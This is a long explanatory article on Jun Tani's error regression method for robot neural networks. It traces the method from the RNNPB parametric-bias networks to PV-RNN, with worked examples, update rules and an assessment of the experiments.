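# Jun Tani's error regression: how top-down anticipation and bottom-up regression interact

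## What is error regression, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Error regression is a method for keeping a robot's predictions consistent with what it senses. A neural network predicts the robot's upcoming sensations. When a prediction fails, the network goes back over a short stretch of the recent past, searches for internal values that would have predicted it better, and continues from those. Jun Tani, the Japanese roboticist who developed the method, started out as a mechanical engineer at a chemical plant firm. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he moved to Sony in 1990, led a laboratory at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute from 2001, became a professor at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology in 2012, and has been a full professor at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology since 2017. He also concludes from this work that conscious awareness arises when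 prediction and perception conflict, though the engineering does not depend on that conclusion.

### Robots without expectations

In the 1990s many roboticists took an approach they called behaviour-based. Earlier robots had reasoned over symbols before they moved, often slowly and badly. The behaviour-based school, whose best-known advocate was Rodney Brooks, connected sensors to motors as directly as possible and let complex behaviour emerge from the robot's interaction with its surroundings. These robots could seek out lights, steer round obstacles and follow a person down a corridor. Tani (2009), in *Autonomy of 'Self' at Criticality*, grants that they are interesting to watch for a while, but says the observer then begins to see them as "steel balls in pinball machines", bouncing from pin to pin until they drop down a hole.

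Tani makes the fuller case in *On the Interactions Between Top-Down Anticipation and Bottom-Up Regression* (2007), an article in Frontiers in Neurorobotics. Brooks and his followers had made "internal models" a forbidden phrase, and Tani replies that robots without them are "blind". A reflex robot does respond to a new sensation with a new movement, but it has no signal that its whole activity has stopped fitting the situation. It applies the same mapping from sensation to action before and after the situation changes, and it has no expectations that the change could violate.

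An internal model supplies the missing signal. If the robot predicts its next sensation, the size of the prediction error (the difference between the predicted and actual sensations) measures how well the robot currently fits its surroundings. In Tani's account, anticipation provides this measure, and regression uses the same error to adjust the robot's internal values until its predictions work again. Tani concedes that no internal model covers the whole world, but the robot can still detect where a partial model fails because the prediction errors grow there.

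A fixed mapping from the current camera image to the next movement is enough for a robot that only has to avoid chairs. But a robot that has to approach an object, push it and return home may receive nearly the same image at two stages that call for different movements, and the mapping will fail there.

Tani was equally unhappy with the older, symbolic approach. In *Self-Organization and Compositionality in Cognitive Brains*, Tani (2014) argues that a planner working in discrete symbols cannot adjust its plan gradually when the plan doesn't match the world. He wanted a plan and a stream of sensations to influence each other until the system settled on a compromise between them, which requires both to be numbers on the same continuous scale.

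### What the network computes

A neural network consists of simple numerical units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. In a recurrent network, some units feed their values back in at the next time step, so the network keeps a trace of what came before. Tani and Ito (2003), in *Self-Organization of Behavioral Primitives as Multiple Attractor Dynamics*, explain why this trace is useful. An arm drawing a figure 8 passes the crossing point twice, so the network needs the trace of the arm's earlier movement, not just its current position, to determine which way it should go next.

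Tani's networks learn from recorded movements, often made by a person guiding the robot's arms by hand. At each step the network receives the current sensory input and joint positions and learns to predict the next ones. The predicted joint positions also serve as commands, so a change in the network's predictions changes the robot's movement. In the small Sony humanoid of the 2014 article, for example, the motor controllers moved the arms to the predicted angles.

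One network can store several movements in a single set of weights. Its latent state, a set of internal values that are not directly observed, determines which movement the network predicts and produces. With one latent state, the humanoid's network predicted a ball rolling from hand to hand, and with another, a ball that the robot lifts and drops. The latent state has taken different forms, from a few special input units in the first networks to a separate set of values for every time step in later ones.

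Correcting a latent state requires working out how that state contributed to the error. This is difficult when each step influences the next and the error appears only thirty steps later. Backpropagation through time treats the successive steps as a chain of copies of the network and works backwards from the error, computing how each earlier value contributed to it. This gives each value a gradient, which measures how fast the error would rise if that value rose slightly. Moving the value in the direction opposite to its gradient reduces the error.

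### The cycle

Choi and Tani (2017), in *Predictive Coding for Dynamic Visual Processing*, and Ahmadi and Tani (2018), in *A Novel Predictive-Coding-Inspired Variational RNN Model for Online Prediction and Recognition*, describe the steps of error regression in much the same order. The procedure uses a regression window, the recent time steps over which the network computes the error and revises its latent states.

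1. Starting at the beginning of the window, the network predicts its way forward to the present. It feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so the real sensations give it no help.
2. The program compares these predictions with its stored record of what the robot sensed and adds up the errors.
3. Backpropagation through time carries the errors back to the latent state.
4. The latent state shifts a little in the direction that reduces the error. The weights stay as training left them.
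5. The network predicts the window again from the new latent state. Steps 1 to 4 repeat until the error is small enough or the passes run out.
6. From the corrected latent state, the network runs on past the present and predicts what comes next, including the robot's next movement.
7. The window slides forward one step, taking in the newest sensation and dropping the oldest, and the cycle starts again.

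Oddly, the correction applies to the past. Jungsik Hwang, who has published with Tani, explains in the blog post *Part 2. How We Do It* that an error now leads the network to revise its estimate from a short time ago. Its present estimate then follows from the revised one.

This takes a lot of computation. In 2007 Tani put the number at 10 to 50 passes for every step the window moves. The ball-playing humanoid used a 30-step window and 50 passes, so it needed 1,500 single-step predictions and as many backward computations before it could take another step. Wirkuttis, Ohata and Tani (2023), in *Turn-Taking Mechanisms in Imitative Interaction*, used 70-step windows for two robots that imitated each other. Ahmadi and Tani note that the network can reduce computation by running the correction only every tenth step, or for only as many passes as time allows.

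### Neither learning nor encoding

In its arithmetic, error regression closely resembles training. Hwang (2018), in *Part 1. What It Is and Why We Do It*, explains it by the comparison. Write E for the error, η for the size of the step, w for a weight and u for a latent value at the start of the window. Then:

- learning: w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w
- error regression: u ← u − η · ∂E/∂u

The two updates have the same form but very different effects. Learning uses whole recorded sequences, repeated 50,000 times for the ball-playing humanoid, and makes a lasting change that affects every movement the network generates. Error regression uses only the last few moments, and its results last until the next correction. This lets a robot switch between activities within a few steps without damaging what it has learned. However, because error regression changes only the latent state, it cannot produce a pattern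 that the weights cannot generate. Tani and Ito encountered this limit early on, with a network that could follow a slower version of a familiar arm movement but not a smaller one.

Most comparable systems find their latent state with an encoder, a second part of the network that learns to turn observations into latent values. A trained encoder needs only one forward pass, which takes far less computation than fifty passes forwards and backwards, but it does not then check its estimate against the observations and improve it. Error regression consists entirely of repeating that check and correction. In Ahmadi and Tani's network, the observations never enter the forward computation and reach the latent state only as errors.

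A third option is to let incoming sensations drive the recurrent network directly at each step, which Tani's group calls sensory entrainment. Hwang cites an experiment by Murata and colleagues in which error regression reacted faster than entrainment. But he doesn't say which method is better, because error regression requires much more computation when the network has to predict something as large as a camera image.

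### A worked example

In the simplest case, the network has a single latent value, p, and predicts a sensation equal to p at every step. The robot has been sensing 0.2, and p is 0.2. Then something in the room changes, and the last four sensations, which make up the window, are 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8.

If the error at each step is half the squared difference between p and the sensation, its gradient is p minus the sensation. The four gradients are 0, 0, −0.6 and −0.6, with a mean of −0.3. Because the mean is negative, p rises, and a step size of 0.5 moves it up by 0.15 to 0.35. On the next pass the mean gradient is −0.15 and p moves to 0.425, then to about 0.46, and so on towards 0.5. It settles there because 0.5 is the mean of the window, which minimizes the total error. But 0.5 describes both situations poorly, since the robot never sensed that value in either one.

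Two steps later both of the old readings have left the window, which now holds only 0.8, and p can climb to 0.8.

Now suppose a higher level of the network still predicts the old situation, and this top-down expectation pulls p towards 0.2 as strongly as the errors pull it towards the sensations. With the window full of 0.8, p settles at 0.5 and stays there however long the robot waits. In general, p settles at (m + 0.2k) / (1 + k), where m is the mean of the window and k is the strength of the top-down pull relative to that of the errors. If the top-down pull were three times as strong, p would settle at 0.35.

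| Readings of 0.8 in the window | p with no pull | p with an equal pull towards 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.425 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The middle column shows that a long window delays recognition. p reaches its new value only after new readings fill the window, which takes four readings here and would take forty with a forty-step window. With a one-step window, p would catch up at once, but a single faulty reading would also move it to 0.8. The same reading moves p no further than 0.35 with the four-step window. Hwang describes another problem with very short windows in real networks. Many different latent states can account for one moment, so the network may settle on a wrong one. His rule of thumb is a window that covers between half a cycle and a full cycle of the movement. The toy example also exaggerates the delay somewhat,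 because it forces one value of p on the whole window. Several of Tani's networks let the latent state vary from step to step, so it can keep the old interpretation in the early part of a window and take up the new one in the later part.

The right-hand column shows that a strong expectation can completely block recognition. If this robot changed its behaviour only when p passed 0.6, it would never change, even though every sensation in its window contradicted its expectation. Tani saw the same problem in a robot arm, which carried on with its first task after he had moved the object if the top-down force was too strong. If the force was too weak, ordinary noise made the arm unstable. He had to set the balance between these extremes by hand.

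### Predictive coding, and a change of names

Error regression resembles predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience in which higher levels of the brain continually predict the signals arriving from below, and the mismatch between prediction and signal travels back up. In this theory, the brain recognises what it perceives by revising its internal state until the mismatch is small, and it learns by improving the model that makes the predictions. Tani's group takes inspiration from the theory, but the group's networks differ from it in their details.

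Other researchers have built recurrent networks on the same principle. The network in *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (2026) also repeatedly adjusts its latent state to balance its own prediction against the current observation, but it corrects only for the current step, not over a window of past steps. According to the paper, a network that always continues from corrected states during training is under less pressure to learn to predict well unaided, and it does poorly when the corrections stop.

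Tani's name for the method changed over several years. In *Learning to Generate Articulated Behavior* (Tani, 2003), the process is called "recall", with the robot recalling the past from the bottom up while it predicts the future from the top down. "Regression" appears the same year in the paper with Ito, and *Self-Organization of Distributedly Represented Multiple Behavior Schemata in a Mirror System* (Tani, Ito and Sugita, 2004) uses the term "regression window". The title of the 2007 article pairs "regression" with "anticipation". The word suits the method in two senses, since the network fits values to data, as in statistical regression, and goes back in time to do so. By 2014 Tani was writing of "the error regression scheme", and that name stuck, although some recent papers from his group describe the same operation in probabilistic terms, as inference of a posterior.

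## How did Tani's first networks, RNNPB, combine anticipation with regression?

In the early 2000s Tani implemented error regression in a recurrent neural network with parametric biases (RNNPB). A parametric bias (PB) is an extra input unit. The ordinary inputs, which are the robot's sensations and joint angles, change at every step, while the PB values change slowly and stay mostly constant during a movement. Error regression adjusts these PB values, which are the network's latent state.

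### Selecting a movement with four numbers

In principle, a recurrent network can store several movements without PB units. Each movement would be an attractor, a pattern of activity to which the network returns after a small disturbance, and a push from outside would switch the network between attractors. But Tani explains in the 2007 article that training hardly ever gives an ordinary network several attractors of the kind its designer wants. PB units make it easier to store several movements because the network then needs only one attractor at a time. One set of PB values gives it an attractor for swinging the arms, and another gives it one for reaching to a point and stopping.

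The PB values are learned during training, along with the weights. All the movements share one set of weights, but each movement has its own PB values. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error across all the movements, and adjusts each movement's PB values to reduce the error on that movement alone. By the end of training, the movements have different points in the space of possible PB values.

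The program produces a movement by setting the PB units to that movement's values and running the network forwards. It recognises a movement by searching, with the weights fixed, for the PB values with which the network best reproduces what the robot observed. If the movement is familiar, the search should end close to the values found for it in training. The robot needs no separate classifier, and it can perform a movement it has recognised because the same values produce it.

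The network's four PB values can describe only a limited range of variation, so the arm that Tani and Ito trained on three reaching and two repeating movements could follow a slower movement but not a smaller one. When they lengthened the cycle of a repeating movement by 30%, recognition found PB values that lengthened the network's own cycle by 27%. When they made the movement 30% smaller, the network's version shrank by only 5%. Adding PB units might not help. In 2007 Tani had not yet worked out how their number affects the network's capacity, and his preliminary tests suggested that a network with more of them generalises less well.

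### The update rule

In its full form, which Tani published in 2003, the rule covers two networks, one above the other. The higher network predicts the PB values of the lower one. The rule acts on an internal value ρ for each PB unit at each step t of the regression window:

δρₜ = k_top · (P̂ − 0.5) + k_bp · (1/l) · Σ δₛ + k_nb · (ρₜ₊₁ − 2ρₜ + ρₜ₋₁)

The first term is the top-down anticipation. P̂ is the PB value, between 0 and 1, that the higher network predicts. A prediction above 0.5 pushes ρ up, and one below 0.5 pushes it down. The push stays the same however close the PB already is to the prediction, whereas the pull in the earlier worked example weakened as the latent value approached the expected one. With k_top at 0.05 and a prediction of 1, the push is 0.025 on every pass.

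The second term is the bottom-up regression. The error signal δₛ reaches the PB unit at step s through backpropagation through time, with its sign set so that following it reduces the error. Summing over about l steps centred on t and dividing by l averages the signal, so a single odd reading has little effect. Tani set k_bp to 0.1, so an average error signal of −0.25 would cancel the top-down push of 0.025.

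The third term compares ρ with its neighbours in time. It is zero if the three values lie on a straight line. If ρ is 1 and both neighbours are 0, the bracket is −2, which lowers ρ. The coefficient k_nb was only 0.005, but together with the averaging, this term keeps the PB nearly flat during a movement and lets it change only when the errors persist.

The program then adds a small fraction of δρ to ρ. It also adds most of the previous change, which speeds up the search. Finally, a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, turns ρ into a PB value between 0 and 1. Tani made the sigmoid steeper as training went on, so the PB units ended up close to 0 or 1.

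The same rule is used in three cases, with different terms in each. Training uses only the errors and the smoothing. Future steps have no errors yet, so the higher network's prediction and the smoothing determine the PB. For the recent past, all three terms apply, so the higher network's prediction and the sensory evidence both act on the same few PB values and can push them in different directions.

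A robot with only one network has no top-down term. In the 2007 article, Tani advises making l, the number of steps averaged over, much smaller than the window. The humanoid robot in the next experiment, however, averaged over 20 steps of a 30-step window and ran about 100 iterations per step, more than the usual 10 to 50.

### Imitating a person

Ito and Tani (2004), in *On-line imitative interaction with a humanoid robot*, tested the single-level network on QRIO, a small Sony humanoid. A person held a coloured ball in each hand and made rhythmic arm movements while the robot's camera tracked the balls. For training, Ito and Tani converted the hand positions into joint angles for the robot, and the network learned to predict four numbers for the person's hands together with eight for the robot's arms. They used four movements, such as swinging both arms sideways or rotating them in phase.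 Each network learned three, and the fourth served as the unfamiliar one.

During the interaction, only errors in predicting the person's hands reached the PB units. Because the network had learned hands and joints as one pattern, PB values that predicted the hands correctly also produced the matching arm movement.

The person then performed the three learned movements in turn, for about 20 seconds each. After each change, the network kept predicting the old movement for several steps before the PB values jumped to a new level and the robot synchronized with the new movement. Each step lasted about 0.4 seconds, so the whole change took a few seconds. The robot made every switch successfully with each of the four sets of movements. In another test, the person stopped for two seconds. The robot kept moving, and when the person started again, it was back in time within a few steps, with only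 a slight change in one PB value. The network was evidently generating its own rhythm, which could adjust to match the person's movement.

Unfamiliar movements had less predictable results. In one case the robot performed the nearest movement it knew, in time with the person. In another it settled into a steady movement that matched none of the movements it had been trained on. In a third the PB values fluctuated and the arms moved erratically. Ito and Tani regard this graded response as an advantage over systems that either accept a movement as one of their templates or reject it. They also concede that erratic movements could do harm and suggest that a second network could learn which PB values to avoid.

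RNNPB did not always store patterns reliably, although *RNNPB Introduction*, a short guide from Tani's group, notes that PB values are continuous and so could ideally encode an infinite number of patterns. When Ito and Tani trained ten networks on all four movements, one network could not follow one of the movements. It couldn't generate that movement unaided either, so the fault was in what it had learned, not in the regression. Its training error was as low as that of the others, so a low training error did not guarantee a usable movement.

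Ito and Tani also let five people who didn't know the robot's movements explore them for an hour each. Most of them eventually found all the movements, but only following the robot didn't work, because their hands then gave it unpredictable input, the PB values kept changing, and neither the person nor the robot settled into a stable pattern.

They compare the PB units to mirror neurons, cells that are active both when a monkey handles an object and when it watches another monkey or a person do the same. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, since many mirror neurons seem to encode the goal of an action, while the PB values encode only the movement.

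### Finding the parts of a movement

For tasks made up of several movements in a row, Tani used the two-level network on an arm with four joints and a camera that tracked the hand and a coloured object. He defined seven behaviour primitives, which are short reusable movements: approaching the object, pushing it, touching it, moving to the centre, drawing a C, drawing a reversed C and returning home. He recorded seven sequences of these primitives by guiding the arm with a handle. One sequence was approaching the object, pushing it and returning home.

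The network received each sequence as a continuous stream of numbers, with nothing to mark where one primitive ended and the next began. Tani also made sure that no primitive was always followed by the same other primitive, because the network could otherwise have treated the pair as a single primitive. After approaching the object, for instance, the arm sometimes pushed it and sometimes went home.

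The lower network had four PB units. It could not predict a whole sequence well with one set of PB values, so during training the values had to change along the way, and the smoothing and the steep sigmoid made them change in jumps. A jump across 0.5 counted as a boundary between segments. The higher network learned only the list of PB patterns and the length of each segment, and it moved forward one step per segment instead of one step per reading, so it could predict "push" after "approach" without predicting every joint angle in between.

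Most of the boundaries fell where Tani had joined his primitives, and most primitives had their own PB pattern, although the network broke some of them into fragments. The number of segments depended heavily on the averaging length, l. A short length gave smaller prediction errors but more fragments, and a long one gave fewer segments but larger errors. Tani tried a range of lengths, compared the number of segments with the true number of primitives, and reported in detail on l = 6. So the network found the boundaries without markers, but Tani chose how finely it divided the sequences, and he knew the correct number of segments when he chose.

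The arm could reuse the same primitives in new sequences. Tani taught it three by training only the higher network, and it reproduced all three closely.

### Moving the object in mid-task

The next test set anticipation and regression against each other. Tani left the lower network unchanged and trained the higher one on two tasks. When the object was in the centre, the arm repeatedly approached it and returned home. When the object was on the left, the arm moved to the centre, drew a C and returned home. The network learned the two tasks as separate sequences, and its training never included a switch from one to the other.

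While the arm was performing the first task, Tani moved the object from the centre to the left. The higher network kept predicting the PB values of the first task, while the sensory errors pushed the PB away from them. Tani varied k_top from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01, with everything else fixed, and ran five trials at each setting. The last column of the table, derived from the update rule with k_bp at 0.1, gives the average error signal needed to cancel a full top-down push.

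| k_top | What the arm did | Error signal that cancels the push |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Failed to perform even the first task properly | Below 0.15 |
| 0.03 to 0.07 | Switched to the second task, tending to take longer as k_top rose | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Above 0.07 | Never switched | Above 0.35 |

Noise disrupted the plan at the low settings, and at the high ones the errors could no longer move the PB.

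With k_top at 0.05, the arm took 20 steps to begin the second task. During those steps, the PB values, the joints and the sensations all fluctuated. The wrong PB values produced odd movements, which produced new prediction errors, which changed the PB values again. The transition took a different course in each of the five trials. Tani suggests that the fluctuation acted as a catalyst, helping the system search for a way from one task to the other. He later called such moments breakdowns and made the separate claim that they are connected with awareness.

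The result demonstrates the mechanism, because prediction errors alone made the arm change task when the object moved, without a rule for changing or a plan to do so in the higher network. It is weak as a measure of performance, since a program with one line of code to check the object's position would have switched at once. Tani describes the workable range as relatively large, but it covers five of the eleven settings on a single pair of tasks, and he found it by trying values. The network could not adjust the balance itself, an ability his later work tried to add. Five trials per setting are also few, because the delay varied widely even at the same setting.

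The evidence for the catalyst idea is even weaker. Tani didn't compare the arm with a version that switched smoothly, so the fluctuation may have helped the change or only delayed it. He names several possible causes, including the interaction between the two levels and the network's sensitivity to small initial differences, but the experiment doesn't show which were responsible.

### One network or one module per movement

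The main alternative at the time was to give each primitive its own small network, or module. Each module predicts the current sensations, and the one that predicts best takes control. Tani had built such a system with Nolfi in 1998, but he thought its drawback was that it could hold no more primitives than it had modules. In an RNNPB, the primitives share weights, and four PB units that act as switches allow 16 combinations. A fifth unit would double that. Tani acknowledges that modular systems can also produce new movements by blending their modules' outputs, but these movements are limited to mixtures of what the modules already do.

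Shared weights can also capture what the training examples have in common. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Tani and colleagues in which a wheeled robot pointed at, pushed or hit one of three coloured objects. One RNNPB learned two-word commands such as "push red" and another learned the movements, and training brought the PB values of each command close to those of its movement. There were 18 possible commands, because each object had a name for its colour and another for its position. The researchers trained 14 of them, and the robot then obeyed all 18. The PB values for the commands formed a regular grid of verbs and nouns, with the four untrained commands in the correct positions. The robot had practised every movement beforehand, so it generalised only the link between words and movements.

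This only works if the examples have something in common. Tani and Ito varied two of the PB values in small steps and mapped how their robot arm moved. Across the region of reaching movements, which resembled each other, the end position changed smoothly. Among the repeating movements, which were unrelated, a small change in the PB values could abruptly change the size or speed of the movement. Tani and Ito see some value in this variety, since a robot could search it for new movements. But error regression works by small adjustments, which in such a region can produce very different movements.

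The other drawback is forgetting, because every movement depends on the same weights and learning a new one changes the old ones. Tani reports that his network suffered catastrophic interference, the complete loss of old memories during new learning, and that it could learn only if it trained on all the movements together. The modular system of 1998 had learned new movements one at a time without this problem. Tani taught the arm three extra sequences without changing the lower network's weights, but those sequences required no new primitives. For a genuinely new movement, Ito and Tani proposed that the network first replay its old movements and then train on the old and new together, but they had not yet tried this with RNNPB. I think this evidence leaves the choice between shared and separate storage unsettled, and Tani treated it as a trade-off.

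Later researchers have kept the small adjustable PB vector but changed what it represents. *Object Recognition, Dynamic Contact Simulation, Detection, and Control (2024)* credits RNNPB to Tani and uses PB values to represent the object in a robot hand and the wear on the hand. *Deep Predictive Model Learning with Parametric Bias (2024)* updates only the PB during operation because adjusting a few numbers is less likely to overfit the latest data than adjusting a full set of weights.

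Sawada, Pitti and Quoy (2025), in *CERNet*, stored a larger repertoire of 26 letter-drawing movements in one network and recognised them by adjusting a vector over a window of 50 steps. When a person moved the robot's arm along one of the learned letters, the network identified it correctly in 68% of 260 trials. The vector has one entry for each letter, assigned in advance, so it is less compact than describing many movements with four numbers.

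The limits on unfamiliar cases also remain. Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro (2026), in *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration*, use the same principle, without tracing it to RNNPB, to estimate where the weight lies inside an object a robot is handling. A single number changes with the prediction errors while the network's weights stay fixed. This adjustment raised the success rate for placing a pouch in a frame from 40.7% to 66.7%. Some of the remaining failures resemble the behavior of Tani's arm with k_top set too high, because the estimate changed too slowly and the robot tried to insert a visibly tilted pouch. In simulated lifting, the robot succeeded more than 90% of the time with weight positions from its training, but only about 30% with new ones.

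## What did the later network, PV-RNN, change, and how well does it work?

RNNPB makes a single prediction for each coming sensation, with no indication of how reliable it is. In *Learning to Perceive the World as Probabilistic or Deterministic*, Murata, Yamashita and colleagues give the example of a robot that has observed event A followed once by B and once by D. A network can assume that some hidden context decides between B and D and try to infer it, or it can treat the outcome as chance and give B and D equal probability. RNNPB can do only the first. The averaging in its update rule damps random fluctuations, but by the same amount in parts of the movement that normally vary a lot as in parts that hardly vary.

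Its successor is the predictive-coding-inspired variational recurrent neural network (PV-RNN), which Ahmadi and Tani published in the journal Neural Computation in 2019. PV-RNN represents a latent state as a probability distribution instead of a single value.

### The steps in between

In 2008 Yamashita and Tani built a network whose units change at different speeds. During training, the fast units came to encode the behaviour primitives and the slow units the order in which to combine them. RNNPB had needed two separate networks for this. The new network didn't need PB units, because error regression could adjust the activity of the fast and slow units directly.

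Between 2013 and 2015, Murata, Tani and others made the network predict a variance along with each sensation, so that an error counts for less where the network predicts a lot of variation. In an experiment with two interacting robots, Murata and colleagues found that a network that learned a precise starting state for each training sequence predicted the other robot's behaviour as certain and acted ahead of it. Without precise starting states, the same network made probabilistic predictions and reacted to what the other robot did. Only the first version needed error regression to recover from a wrong guess, since incoming sensations were enough for the second.

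However, the variance applied only to the network's output. Ahmadi and Tani (2017), in *How Can a Recurrent Neurodynamic Predictive Coding Model Cope with Fluctuation*, point out that such a network can handle noise in its sensory input but not in its internal states. When a person speeds up and slows down, its timing errors accumulate and it copes badly. For years nobody could put randomness inside the network, because backpropagation cannot pass through a random draw. Kingma and Welling solved this in 2013 by writing the random value as z = μ + σε, where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and ε a separate random number. The gradients for μ and σ can then be computed as usual.

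### Prior, posterior and adaptive vectors

PV-RNN has ordinary recurrent units, d, and about a tenth as many random ones, z. From the previous values of d, it computes a mean and a standard deviation for each z. This is the prior, the distribution that the network predicts from the past alone. The posterior, the distribution revised in the light of observations, comes from a similar computation with one addition, the adaptive vector A:

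- μ of the posterior = tanh(W₁ · dₜ₋₁ + A_μ)
- log σ of the posterior = W₂ · dₜ₋₁ + A_σ

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the mean between −1 and 1. The network draws z from the posterior, updates d, and predicts the sensation from both.

Because sensations reach PV-RNN only as errors, all information specific to one sequence has to pass through A and z. In earlier networks of this kind, the d units received the data directly and could often reproduce it without z, so z ended up carrying little information. Errors from later steps also travel back to A, so its value at one step contains information about what comes afterwards. Training finds a separate A for every step of every training sequence, and the program can discard them all once the weights are trained.

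Both training and error regression maximise the same quantity:

L = Σₜ ( E_q[log P(Xₜ | dₜ, zₜ)] − w · KL[q(zₜ) ‖ p(zₜ)] )

The first term, the expected log-likelihood, measures how probable the network's predictions made the actual sensations Xₜ, averaged over values of z drawn from the posterior q. It falls as prediction error grows. The KL divergence in the second term measures how much q differs from the prior p, and the meta-prior, w, sets the weight of that difference.

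If the prior and posterior have the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by Δ, the KL divergence is Δ²/(2σ²). A difference of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.5 when σ is 0.5, but 12.5 when σ is 0.1. Errors therefore need to be much larger to move the latent state when the prior is narrow than when it is wide. In Tani's arm experiment, the coefficient k_top was constant throughout a task. In PV-RNN, the strength of the top-down influence varies from step to step depending on what the network has learned, and the experimenter sets only the overall scale.

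During online use, A starts at zero, and error regression adjusts only the values of A inside the regression window. Values that leave the window keep their last setting. There is no A to adjust beyond the newest observation, so the network predicts the future from the prior alone.

In PV-RNN, errors arise at the sensory output and travel back through every layer. In neuroscientific models of predictive coding, each layer makes its own prediction and passes its error only to the layer above. Ahmadi and Tani chose to send errors back through the whole network so that they could use the standard tools for recurrent networks. They state that PV-RNN is not a model of the brain and does not explain neurological data.

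### How w shapes what the network learns

Ahmadi and Tani first trained PV-RNN on sequences of digits in a repeating pattern: a 1, a 0, and then a random digit that was 1 about 70% of the time. With w at 0.1, the network could reproduce its 24-step training sequences for 22 steps on average, but it had memorised them. A large w forces the prior and posterior together, and both had narrowed until hardly any randomness was left. When the network ran freely, its output still looked irregular because its chaotic internal dynamics magnified tiny differences, but the digits had the wrong statistics. With w at 0.0001, the prior was hardly trained, and the network broke even the fixed rules. The network captured the pattern best with w at 0.025, where the prior was wide mainly at the random steps.

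A harder test used noisy variations of circles, figure-eights and triangles, which another network generated from a person's tablet drawings. PV-RNN learned 16 of these sequences and then predicted a new 6,400-step sequence, using a 50-step window and 30 passes per step. In a separate test on 32 sequences, it fitted a single 200-step window with 1,000 passes and then continued unaided. A person judged whether the next three shapes came in the right order.

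| w in training | One-step error | Five-step error | Next three shapes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0101 | 0.0325 | 41% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0073 | 0.0274 | 53% |
| 0.00025 | 0.0042 | 0.0234 | 59% |
| 0.00015 | 0.0038 | 0.0270 | 38% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0034 | 0.0375 | 22% |
| 0.00001 | 0.0083 | 0.0578 | 9% |

An intermediate w of 0.00025 worked best for all but the shortest predictions. Even the 59% figure understates the network's performance, because some of the transitions between shapes were random. In the last row, where w was 0.00001, the network fitted the observations inside the window more closely than with 0.00025 but predicted what followed much worse. The posterior could fit the past freely, but the prior, which generates the predictions, had learned very little.

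Nobody knows in advance which value of w will be best. It was 0.025 for the digits, 0.00025 for the drawings and 0.5 for the robot in the next experiment. Ahmadi and Tani found these values by trying several, and training did not converge when they let the network learn w.

### Is error regression better than an encoder?

Ahmadi and Tani tested PV-RNN on two small humanoid robots placed face to face. One performed a sequence built from fifteen movements, and the other had to imitate it from the position of the first robot's hands. They compared PV-RNN with VRNN, a variational recurrent network that learns its posterior through an encoder. For predictions one step ahead, PV-RNN's mean squared error was 0.00254 and VRNN's was 0.00641. For predictions five steps ahead, the errors were 0.00473 and 0.00943.

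The comparison was fair in several respects. Both networks had the same number of units, each ran with the best of five values of w, and VRNN even received 20 steps of joint angles at the start that PV-RNN did not. Ahmadi and Tani conclude that the result demonstrates the effectiveness of error regression. But the networks differed in more than error regression. VRNN took sensations as direct input, and its posterior learned from the current observation only, whereas PV-RNN's adaptive vectors also learned from later ones. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, so the result favours PV-RNN as a whole rather than error regression in particular. A VRNN with error regression added at the test stage would have been a cleaner control, but Ahmadi and Tani report no such test.

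PV-RNN also used far more computation. With a 10-step window and 100 passes, each step took 205 milliseconds, about twice the limit for real-time control. Both networks therefore worked from recorded movements.

### Running on live robots

Later robots do run error regression in real time. Fukushima and Tani (2026), in *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots*, used it ten times a second on Torobo, a humanoid whose joints yield when a person pushes them. In each tenth of a second, the network made 50 passes over a 100-step window, or 5,000 single-step predictions, compared with 1,000 per step in the 2019 experiment. Sawada and Tani (2026), in *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning*, reached 20 updates a second on the same type of robot, with 10 passes over a 500-step window. It helps that the networks were small, with 60 d units each, compared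 with 210 in 2019. The inputs were small too, and Fukushima and Tani reduced the camera image to two numbers for the object's position.

Their robot learned to pick up an object and put it back in the centre of the workspace. If the tutor had corrected the robot while it acted on its own predictions, it succeeded in 90% of tests after ten rounds of teaching, compared with 10% if the tutor had moved its arms while they were passive. The robot used error regression in the tests in both cases, so the comparison is evidence about the teaching method rather than about error regression. But error regression let the robot adjust to the tutor's corrections as they happened. Between rounds, the network generated examples of its old movements and trained on them together with the new one, much as Ito and Tani had proposed for RNNPB in 2004.

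Sawada and Tani dropped the rule that the weights stay fixed. Their network started with random weights and learned three arm movements from a person in five minutes, adjusting both A and the weights throughout. When nothing limited the weight changes, it forgot a movement almost as soon as that movement left the window. They therefore scaled the changes by the network's current free energy, which combines its prediction error with the w-weighted divergence between posterior and prior. The weights then changed quickly when the network fit recent events poorly and hardly at all when it fit them well. In tests on recorded teaching, this raised the share of predicted continuations containing movements that had left the window from 0.0% to 23.1%. A constant learning rate with the same average gave only 0.2%, so the timing of the changes mattered. The scaling only partly remedied forgetting, and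 the tests involved only three movements.

### Letting the error set the balance

The robot can use a different value of w during interaction from the one used in training. In training, w shapes the prior. During interaction the prior is already fixed, so w only determines how far error regression can move the posterior away from it. The higher w is, the more closely the network keeps to its learned predictions instead of following the sensations.

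Oyama, Matsumoto and Tani (2025), in *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering*, made w switch between two such values according to the network's own recent error. In their simulation, the network observed one of four cyclic patterns it had learned. When its average error over the last 300 steps fell low enough, w tended to jump from 0.01 to 100, and the network drifted through its other patterns regardless of what it was observing. The error then rose until w dropped back and the network returned to the observed pattern. This happened about 1.8 times per 1,000 steps. Oyama and colleagues compare the drift to mind-wandering, but the resemblance is qualitative, and they did not fit the model to human data.

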